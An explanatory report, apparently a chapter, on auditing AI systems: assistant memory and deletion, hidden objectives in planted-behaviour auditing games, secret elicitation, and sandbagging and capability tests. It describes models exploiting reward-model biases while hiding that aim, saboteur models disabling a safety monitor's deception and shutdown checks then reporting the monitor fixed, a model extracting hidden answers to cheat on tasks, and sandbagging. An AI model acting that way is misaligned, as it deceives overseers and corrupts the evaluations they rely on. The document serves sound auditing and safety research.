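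A model may also write reasoning that it doesn't need. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and checked whether the answer changed. In general-purpose models, it changed less than 18% of the time. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. A model might be able to reconstruct a missing sentence, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the sentence was irrelevant. But the result suggests caution about treating written reasoning as a record of how the model decided.

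If a model writes that it is favouring an applicant because of religion, the auditor generally has a good lead, but a model's failure to mention religion is only weak evidence that it isn't using it. Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where a model has to work through the steps to get an answer, than on sorting résumés, where plausible reasons are easy to produce. Auditors can best use written reasoning to choose which facts to vary in a paired-input test.

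### What assistants remember, and what users can see

Varying only the current message is not enough to test an assistant with memory, because its decision may depend on something the user typed months earlier. Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It's (Getting) Personal*, explain that such an assistant may save whole chats, details such as names and locations, or a model-written summary, and later retrieve the entries closest in meaning to the new request. Some systems also compress a person's behaviour into a string of numbers, and even their developers find it hard to tell which characteristics the numbers capture.

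*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had stored about 80 users, who requested their records under European data-protection law and donated them. The researchers found 2,050 memory entries and traced each to the message that had triggered it. They searched these messages for words like "remember" and "save" and found no explicit request in 96% of cases, though this method may miss indirect requests.

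About 28% of the entries contained personal data as the law defines it, and 52% described the person's mental life, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT shouldn't store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. Yet 7% of entries fell into the law's most sensitive categories. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and its labels for the legal categories matched those of human reviewers only 74% of the time.

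Dash and colleagues judged that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had written. An auditor looking for invented facts or excessive inferences should probably begin with the other 16%.

Many services let people view stored information and delete particular memories, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI*. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested whether these controls work in five assistants. They invented two people, gave each 83 personal facts with unusual values, and had them reveal the facts in ordinary chats without asking the assistant to remember anything. The researchers then deleted the chat history but kept the assistant's long-term memory, looked at the memory page, and asked the assistant about each fact. They then deleted everything, waited 48 hours and asked again.

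The first two columns of the table below give the share of the 83 facts that appeared at least once. The last column gives the share of answers that contained the right value, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

| Assistant | Facts on the memory page | Facts recovered by asking about each one | Correct answers after full deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 71% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 35% | 23.8% |
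| Gemini | 0% | 30% | 0.0% |
| Replika | 39% | 48% | 13.4% |
| Claude | 25% | 25% | 0.6% |

On average, asking about each fact recovered 21 points more than the memory page showed. The two figures matched for Claude, but when the researchers combined every method of checking, they found 26 facts in its memory, only 21 of which were on its page.

How an auditor asks also affects the result. When the researchers asked Copilot directly for a user's date of birth, it replied that it had not stored it, but its response to a different kind of prompt included the date. After deletion, none of Gemini's answers to direct questions were correct, but 2.9% of its responses to more adversarial prompts were. An assistant's statement that it doesn't have a piece of information is therefore poor evidence that the information has been deleted.

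The study covered only two invented people, used free accounts and took place in June and July 2026. Most of the facts had unusual values that a system was unlikely to guess, but it could have guessed one like gender. The researchers also couldn't tell from outside whether a fact had survived because it remained in a leftover summary or a separate store, or because its deletion was still in progress.

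### Comparing the log, the profile and the behaviour

An auditor with access to the company's records can learn more by comparing what people typed, the profile the system stored and the decisions it made.

If the profile that Ana's tutor keeps of her contains the entry "anxious about fractions", the auditor first looks in the log for the messages behind it. If there are none, the system may have made the entry up or received it from another service. The auditor also checks whether the system has stored facts that Ana mentioned but the school's policy forbids the tutor to keep. This check should include summaries, because the software may have copied a fact into one before anyone deleted the original chat.

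The tutor may not use the entry. The software may never retrieve it, or may add it to the prompt without changing the reply. The auditor can check the retrieval records, then run the same request several times with the entry and several times without it. This is a paired-input test in which the fact that varies is a memory.

If the tutor stops praising Ana's wrong answers when the entry is gone, the entry was affecting its behaviour. If the praise continues, the tutor may have another copy of the fact, be inferring from her current message that she is anxious, or praise everyone. Repeating the request in a new account with neutral wording would help distinguish these explanations.

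### Inferring a hidden profile from choices

A company may refuse to show its stored user profiles or keep them in a form that nobody can read. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* that an outsider can still learn what is in them. Their method, UMPeek, relies on the choices an agent makes when a request leaves something open. If someone asks a person's agent to suggest restaurants without mentioning diet, and the agent keeps choosing vegetarian ones, its profile of that person probably includes a vegetarian diet. UMPeek uses only the agent's replies and visible actions in ordinary tasks, without asking the agent what it remembers.

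The researchers graded the inferred facts by F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Across four sets of test cases and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.100. The researchers then tested the methods on memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, with at most three requests for each fact. UMPeek averaged 0.500, and the best alternative averaged 0.180.

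The researchers tested each of the three services with invented people and only 20 facts, after confirming that the service had retained each fact. The results therefore show how much a profile can reveal once a fact is in it, but not how often these services retain such facts.

An auditor who can predict a system's decisions may still be wrong about the information behind them. On Amazon's service, another method predicted the agent's choices almost as well as UMPeek did, but UMPeek scored two and a half times as high at identifying the underlying fact.

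Li and colleagues also tested defences. Two screened each reply before the agent sent it. After 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much against one of these defences as it did without any, and about 90% as much against the other, because replies that seem harmless separately can reveal a good deal together. A third defence compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the profile, and withheld some of those that differed. This reduced UMPeek's score to 0.187, but also made the agent worse at its tasks. The trade-off is hard to avoid because a vegetarian, for example, wants the agent to choose vegetarian restaurants, and those choices reveal the user's diet.

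### Tracking information through an agent

An agent can also pass on stored facts much more directly. Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails and gave it prompts that might draw on its memory. Gemini sent 59 of the 83 facts to an outside recipient at least once, although none of them was in the current chat. In another experiment, users pasted documents containing phrases such as "remember this" into Copilot and asked only for help with the text. Copilot stored 65% of the facts in these documents, compared with 40% in ordinary chats. It apparently treated these phrases as instructions from the user.

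Information-flow tracking is a way to prevent both problems. Software around the model attaches a label to each piece of data when it arrives, such as "Ana, private", "school, public" or "web page, untrusted". Whenever the agent produces something from several pieces of data, the result gets all their labels:

labels(result) = labels(input 1) ∪ labels(input 2) ∪ …

The symbol ∪ means the result has every label found on any input. Before the agent acts, the software compares the labels with a rule for that action.

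Suppose Ana's tutor emails a publisher to ask for worksheets, with her memory file in its context. The email gets the label "Ana, private", so the software blocks it or asks the school for approval, even if the email never mentions Ana, because her file may have influenced the request. A request for worksheets for anxious beginners would reveal something about her, as the restaurant choices did about a diet. A similar rule could stop any text labeled "untrusted" from triggering a write to memory. The software also has to save the labels with each memory entry, or they will be missing when the agent retrieves it in a later session.

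The method can guarantee that private data won't reach a recipient the rules forbid, whatever the model does. For this to hold, the labels must be correct, the software must carry them through every step, and every action the agent takes must go through the check. A filter that looks for suspicious replies can't guarantee this, because it has to recognise the private information each time. The guarantee covers only where data can go. An approved recipient can still misuse the data, and somebody can write a bad rule.

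The main drawback is excessive caution. A model can use anything in its context when it writes, so the software has to attach every label in the context to each output. After the tutor has read a few private files and web pages, the rules may block almost everything it tries to do. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping private data away from the model. For example, the model can write an email with a placeholder for Ana's address, and the software can fill in the address after the check. Alternatively, a separate component can read her file and return only "yes" or "no" to a fixed question. Even that answer reveals something, so a person has to decide whether the disclosure is acceptable.

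Labels show an auditor what could have influenced a decision, which is often much more than what did influence it. They can still save work by ruling sources out. If Ana's memory file never entered the context, the auditor doesn't need to test whether its entries affected the reply.

Tracking can't follow knowledge held in the model's weights, because it starts when data enters the running system, after training has already set those weights. Each training example adjusted many of the same weights as every other example, so no weight can be labeled with a single source. The software could label the whole model with every source in its training data, but every output would then carry every label, and the check would have to allow or block all outputs. Training-data attribution can estimate which examples contributed to a reply, but estimates aren't enough for a guarantee.

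If the bank's model learned during training that people in a certain postcode tend to be poor, the labels will show that it had access to the applicant's postcode, but not that it treated the postcode as a sign of income. Similarly, if Ana's tutor learned that flattery keeps anxious pupils online, the labels on its flattery will identify her messages and her memory file, but not what it learned about flattery. To look for these learned associations, an auditor would have to vary the inputs and compare how the systems behave.

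## Searching for hidden objectives

An auditor needs some idea of which fact matters in order to vary the inputs. When the objective is hidden, the auditor may not have one. A tutoring assistant that had learned to prolong its sessions might flatter pupils, end each lesson on an unsolved puzzle, or explain things a little too vaguely so that pupils have to ask again. An auditor who looked only for flattery would miss the other two.

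It is also hard to measure how good auditors are at finding hidden objectives. When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model has no hidden objective or the auditors missed it. Researchers therefore practise on models in which they have planted one themselves.

### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one team plants an objective in a model and confirms that the model acts on it. The team can then mark the auditors' answer right or wrong because it knows what it planted. With enough models, the team can count how many objectives the auditors miss. If some of the models have nothing planted in them, it can count false positives too.

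Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. The objective they planted was to get high scores from reward models, the networks that rate a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model can have biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The researchers trained a language model on synthetic documents describing 52 such biases, then trained it to exploit them without disclosing that aim. A model with this objective has quirks that look unrelated to an auditor, such as putting chocolate into recipes where it doesn't belong, recommending films nobody asked about and reminding people to vote.

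The researchers left five of the biases out of the later training to check that they had given the model a goal and not just a set of habits. A model that exploits a bias it has only read about is applying a general aim to a new case. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could practise on it, and their version passed this check.

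*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the original model detected the objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and nobody can play the game again after learning the answer. So Anthropic gave the game to an automated investigator, a language model that can chat with the target, search its training data and use tools for reading its activations. According to Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the investigator solved the game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many investigators working in parallel raised the rate to 42%.

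Using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning, so an auditor who could only chat with the model would probably have done much worse. Anthropic also used this game while developing the investigator, so both success rates may be inflated.

### How the tools work

The most familiar tool is an interview. Petri, Anthropic's open-source interviewing tool, starts from a short instruction such as "find out whether the tutor lets a tired pupil stop". A language model then plays the pupil, adapting its questions to the tutor's replies. Another model scores the transcripts for worrying or bizarre behaviour, and the auditor reads the highest-scoring ones. In a test by Anthropic, an interviewing agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

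Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. An auditor might start the tutor's reply with "The real reason I praise Ana is that". A language model picks each word to fit the words before it, so it is less likely to finish that sentence with a refusal. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message, or continue a plain document with no chat format, because a model that has learned to keep a secret as an assistant may reveal it when writing as somebody else.

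These methods may need many attempts. Sampling the user's side of the conversation from the original reward-pleasing model revealed something about its biases in only 1.2% of samples, so an auditor who took 20 samples would have had a 79% chance of learning nothing about them. Having the model complete a third-person description of the assistant worked in 11.4% of samples. In the replication by Sheshadri and colleagues, however, both methods almost always failed.

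Prefilling can also produce false positives, because a harmless model still has to finish the sentence it is given. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried ten prefilling and role-changing prompts on five models with hidden behaviours and five matched models without them. The two groups produced the behaviours at indistinguishable rates. An auditor should therefore run the same prompts on a comparison model and treat anything they produce as a lead to check in ordinary conversation.

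Other tools read the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations into a small number of features, chosen from many thousands, each with a description based on the text that activates it. The auditor asks the model something like "What is your goal?" and reads the list of active features. In the replicated reward-pleasing model, one feature was active when the model recommended a film, added needless decimal places or exploited several other biases. It was also active on the training documents about those biases, which suggests the quirks had a common cause. But in the original Llama the same feature responds mainly to text about chemistry and technology, so its usual description would not have told an auditor much. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with human teams and are unsure whether the feature would have helped such a team.

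The auditor can use an activation decoder, like those described earlier for user models, to ask about every word of a reply and look for answers that recur.

Searching the training data can explain a quirk found with another tool. Semantic search matches meaning rather than exact wording, so an auditor who has noticed the model adding chocolate to recipes can search for text about assistants that do this. In this game, that could lead to a document about reward models, and from there to the other biases. An auditor of Ana's tutor could search for anything that rewards long sessions.

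Investigators get the most from these tools by combining them. In one of Anthropic's examples, an automated investigator used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models instead of one. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, while others, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, appear only in certain conversations. In one, which is close to what the tutor might learn, the model steers conversations so that the user becomes attached to it. The researchers planted the behaviours using either example conversations or documents that describe the behaviour, and made some models more resistant to questioning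 than others.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target model, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It investigated each target 16 times with each tool and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
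| Continuing plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri interviews | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scoring was lenient, since an investigator could be wrong nine times out of ten and still count as successful. In a real audit, somebody would have to follow up every guess. All 56 models also had something to find, so these rates don't show how often the investigator would flag a harmless model.

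Prefilling and the two related tools made almost no difference until a helper model wrote dozens of varied prompts for them. On its own, the investigator hardly used them. It never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often wrote openings that the target would probably have produced anyway.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. Sometimes the tool distracted the investigator. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without them, and many used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, which sent investigators after false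 leads.

In other cases the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigators kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A clue is much easier to recognise when you know the answer, so when a tool's developers point to a telling feature, this is weak evidence that an auditor would have noticed it.

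The tools that read or change activations helped with some targets. For a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation decoder. But it succeeded in 15 runs when it used prefilling with a helper model, a method that doesn't require access to the activations.

The way researchers planted a behaviour affected investigators' success about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all the tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents, and 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned them from example conversations and resisted questioning best. In the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested a tool only on the easy models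 would badly overestimate how well it works.

Two later tools have done better than the original white-box ones. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a new version of honesty steering that raised an investigator's success on the document-trained models to 83% to 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. But plain-text continuation with a helper model had already reached 83% to 87% on these models, and the new steering has no published result on the harder models.

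The other tool makes a model describe its own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in almost 600 copies of a model. They trained one small set of added weights, the adapter, that made each copy report its own behaviour when asked. An auditor attaches the adapter to a new copy and asks the same questions. With the adapter, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time on AuditBench. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58% for plain-text continuation, so the adapter's lead may be very small. The adapter also has to be trained on the same original model that the audited copy came from, so an outside auditor would need that model's weights.

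### Facts a model denies knowing

An auditor may also want to recover specific knowledge that a model uses but does not reveal when asked. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied this with a model that acts as if it knows the user's gender. They trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, on 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman in one version and a man in another. The training data never stated the user's gender. The trained model gave advice that fitted that gender, but when users asked what gender they were, it replied that it had no information about this.

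The model had learned one assumption about everybody's gender, unlike the user models that probes try to read, which are estimates about each person based on their messages. Ana's tutor could learn a similar assumption if nearly all the pupils in its training data were girls, and no entry in Ana's memory file would reveal it.

The researchers used a smaller language model as the auditor. They told it that the other model secretly knew the user's gender and asked it to guess the gender, so random guesses would be right half the time. When the researchers prefilled the start of the other model's answer as though it were about to disclose the secret, the auditor was right more than 90% of the time. Prefilling also worked on a model that followed coded instructions but refused to decode them. It was less effective on a third model, which gave hints about a secret word, but improved when the researchers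 also asked for the word in another language.

White-box tools also helped, but less. One of them, the logit lens, translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make most likely. These tools often found little when the auditor asked directly for the secret, because a model can refuse without using what it knows. They are more informative when the model answers an ordinary question whose answer depends on the secret, such as what to wear to a wedding.

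An interviewer might not need any of these tools, since Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a longer conversation could uncover the secrets. A paired-input test would also be a natural choice. The auditor could ask the same question as a man and as a woman, then see which version's advice matches the advice given to someone who hasn't stated a gender.

### Topics a model won't discuss

The gender auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) wanted to list every subject a model refuses to discuss, without deciding in advance what might be on the list.

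The method works like a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links. It gives the model the phrase "a sensitive topic" and the opening of an answer that lists forbidden subjects, which the model then continues. The crawler takes up to ten subjects from the answer and discards duplicates. For each new subject, the model writes six requests for help and then tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the crawler records the subject and can use it to start another round. This test is important because the model might invent forbidden subjects to complete the list.

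Rager and colleagues first tried this on Tulu 3, an open model whose published safety data covers 36 kinds of request that it should refuse. The method found 83% of them. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 77% and took fewer prompts, so the method added little on a model that doesn't conceal those topics.

It gained much more on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a released reasoning model. Direct questions produced no sign of political censorship, but the prefilled method found refusals about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The researchers then examined a version that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. When they stored its weights as 8-bit numbers, a common way to save memory, the model refused to discuss ten groups of topics that it discussed at full precision.

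A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had been testing the full-precision model but serving customers the compressed one. Perplexity fixed the problem in April 2025. This case is among the best evidence that such searches are useful in practice, because nobody had planted the behaviour for a game and the company's own tests had missed it.

The method can't distinguish deliberate refusals from accidental results of training. It also requires a service that allows prefilling, which most commercial services did not when Rager and colleagues wrote their paper.

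### Three open saboteurs

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write research code and help test their successors, so a model that sabotaged this work could make the next one less safe. The company has cited its audits as evidence that its models don't sabotage it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether such an audit would catch a model that did.

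Researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated interviewer produced about 2,100 transcripts using the settings of a real audit. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models had been trained to sabotage.

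He classified all five correctly. He was more than 97% sure about each saboteur and put the chance of sabotage below 50% for each harmless model. The evidence was often blatant. For example, when one saboteur had to repair a crashing safety monitor, it changed the code to stop the monitor from looking for deception or attempts to avoid shutdown, then reported that the service was fixed.

These models were not trained to hide their sabotage from an audit. The result shows that the audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, which is a useful minimum, but it provides little evidence about a model that hides its aims. A saboteur that recognised the audit as a test might behave well until it was over. The saboteurs also damaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the game easier by giving the interviewer more chances to catch them.

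The automated part of the audit would have missed two of the three saboteurs on its own. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but its overall report left them out and its average scores barely moved. In a hypothetical audit where 10 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is only 2.04. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

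The saboteurs were harder to identify because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out from the released Sonnet 4.5 on average scores alone, but so would the two harmless models.

Reading the worst transcripts would not catch a model whose work was only slightly poor, since each failure would look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare the model's average performance with what the model should be able to do. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated auditors do this effectively.

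### Do planted objectives resemble learned ones?

A planted objective is probably easier to find than one a model picks up during ordinary training. Researchers usually plant it with brief training on a single subject, which leaves clear traces in the activations unless they mix in ordinary text. For example, in an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues had not mixed unrelated conversations into the training of two of their models, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the one with the secret word.

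Shenoy and colleagues found a related effect. A model reported a planted behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when they planted it after training the adapter, but in only 8% to 10% when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. Goals that a commercial model acquires early may be hard to find for the same reason, because a tool that has learned to detect changes has nothing to compare them with.

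Planting could also make a behaviour harder to find. The researchers deliberately prepared many of these models to withstand questioning, whereas a tutor that drifted into flattery might not tend to hide it. Success rates on planted behaviours are therefore best used for comparing tools, and are a poor estimate of the chance that an audit would catch a real hidden objective.

Tests on released models avoid the artificiality of planted behaviours, but there is no complete list of what these models have learned to check the results against. Anthropic reports that, during the audit of Claude Opus 4, its interviewing agent found behaviours that nobody had planted, including what the company calls a "spiritual bliss" state, but nobody knows what the agent missed.

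A partial solution is to use behaviours that others have already discovered. Kane and colleagues did this with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Finding prompts that trigger the false claim took a large automated search, and the same search found none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs.

Kane and colleagues fine-tuned the model on blatant examples of each behaviour but let the training change only a fraction p of the adjustable weights. They then calculated

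R = score after training the fraction p / score after training all of them

where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The idea is that a little training is enough to bring out a behaviour the model already has, while a new one takes more. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for both of the others. The method also picked out a tendency of Gemma 3 27B, another released model, to express distress in long conversations.

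An auditor can use this test without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but has to suspect the behaviour and write examples of it. The right fraction also varies. The model learns nothing if the fraction is too small and learns everything equally well if it is too large. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

These searches found behaviours in released models, but an objective is harder to establish. On the replicated reward-pleasing model, the adapter built by Shenoy and colleagues drew out 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it, but the model never mentioned that it was trying to please reward models. An auditor with that list would still have to guess what the biases have in common, then test the guess on cases where pleasing a reward model and helping the user call for different answers.

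## Testing for hidden capabilities

An auditor who finds no hidden objective in a system will still want to know what the system could do if it had one, or if someone used it to cause harm. For example, to test whether a tutoring assistant could manipulate an anxious child, the auditor would have it try to manipulate a fictional one and score the attempt. A poor score would be reassuring only if the assistant had performed as well as it could.

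### Why a score is a lower bound

If a model solves 60 of 100 problems by legitimate means and without lucky guesses, it can solve those 60. The 40 failures are harder to interpret, because a model can fail at something it is able to do, so its score is a lower bound on its ability. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) applies this reasoning to every test that only gives a model inputs and reads its outputs.

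Some causes of the gap are mundane. The prompt may be unclear, or may not mention that the marking software accepts only a single letter as the answer. The model may lack a tool that real users would have, such as a way to run code or keep notes.

A model's training can also hide its capabilities. If a developer tries to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, shallow unlearning can leave the knowledge in the weights and only stop the model from using it in ordinary conversation. A model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its ability, either as a strategy or as a result of training. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a malicious developer could train a model to sandbag so that it passes safety tests. Developers could also cause sandbagging by accident. For instance, training a model to stop refusing requests might teach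 it to agree and then do the job badly.

### How the test set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. On one day in September 2026, the foundation that runs it published two very different scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The difference came from the harness, the software that gives a model its task, carries out its moves and controls what it retains between steps.

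ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two harnesses. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize ran each harness at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

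| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An auditor who had run only the low-effort test on the standard harness would have badly underestimated Astra. Extra reasoning did not make up for the standard harness's limits. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat its best standard score by 34 points. The 99.9% run was also cheaper than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 compared with $26,098, so a tight budget wouldn't have stopped anyone from reaching the higher capability.

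Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. A safety auditor should care more about the adapter score, because users will have those features.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits it made this mistake too. The standard harness also partly explains why Sol scored so low. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations were enough to triple its results.

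Scoring rules can matter as much as the harness. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

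| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability, except when the model cheats. If the auditor counts cheating as a success, the score can exceed the model's real ability. If the auditor counts it as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide.

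METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. When a model cheats this much, an auditor should report the score under each rule, along with the rate of cheating.

### Elicitation, step by step

Better prompts are a sensible first step in eliciting a model's best performance because they take the least effort. The auditor states the task and answer format clearly, adds worked examples and tries several wordings.

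Trying many prompts and keeping the best can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an auditor tries 16 prompts, each on a different set of 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with all of them. The best-scoring prompt will average about 59%. The auditor should therefore choose a prompt using one set of questions and measure the model on another.

The next step is to add the tools that a determined user could obtain. In a further experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code while it played. For one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. A test without a code tool would not have revealed these abilities.

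**Repeated attempts** matter because a user can ask again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. But attempts tend to fail for the same reason, so it is better to run all 20 than to rely on this calculation. Repeated attempts help a user who can recognise the right answer, such as someone trying to break into a computer. They help much less when the user can't tell which answer is right, as with 20 conflicting medical diagnoses.

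In the last and strongest step, the auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on correct solutions to the task, then tests it on different questions.

### Why a little training can bring a skill back

Teaching a model physics takes a lot of training, and the knowledge is spread over many of its weights. Stopping the model from using that knowledge can take much less training. A few correct examples may be enough to make the model use it again, although they contain far too little information to teach anyone physics.

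Le and colleagues found direct evidence of this in eleven models, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, which they had trained to answer science questions correctly only when the input contained a password. They compared each model's average activations when it was answering honestly and when it was underperforming. The difference gave a direction v, scaled to length one. They then moved the activations h to their usual honest position t along that direction:

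h′ = h − (hᵀv)v + tv

Here hᵀv is the current position, which the formula replaces with t. In one small model the position was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. As the researchers moved it from the first value towards the second, accuracy stayed low for a while, then rose steeply about three fifths of the way along, as it would if the position acted as a switch. Across the eleven models, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy, even though it contained no information about any particular question. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%.

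The researchers also tested a model with a more robust lock. Neither the edit nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the lost accuracy, but the password restored nearly all of it. So a model may still have a skill even if training fails to raise its score.

If training raises the score, the auditor must determine whether the model has recovered an old skill or learned a new one. Training on very few examples helps, because the model can learn little from them. The auditor should also give the same training to a comparison model that isn't hiding anything and see how much it gains. If the gain comes from one example and carries over to quite different questions, recovery is the more likely explanation. If the score keeps rising as the auditor adds examples, the model is probably learning. Kane and colleagues use much the same reasoning in their search for existing behaviours, which lets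 training change only a small fraction of a model.

These signs can mislead, and an auditor of a commercial model has no password to check them against. Researchers who build the models themselves know the password, so they can measure how often auditors are wrong.

### A game with three innocent models

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested for hidden capabilities in an auditing game. One team of three or four people built five models, and another team of about the same size had to decide which were sandbagging, and on which tests. The best-known game about hidden objectives used a single model that had one. In this game, three of the five models were harmless, and the builders could give them odd habits that might look suspicious.

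The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The builders had to show that each sandbagging model did at least 10 percentage points better on at least one test when it was given its password. Without that proof, nobody could have told whether a model was holding back or had lost the skill.

The auditors had the weights, activations and test transcripts of all five models, and could change any input. They did not know how the builders had trained the models and could not look at the originals. They also had one small model they knew was harmless, Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison. In the first round they had 160 working hours between them and could not train the models. In the second round they had 80 more hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct solutions per test.

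They estimated the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for a harmless one.

| Model | What it was | Sandbagging? | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
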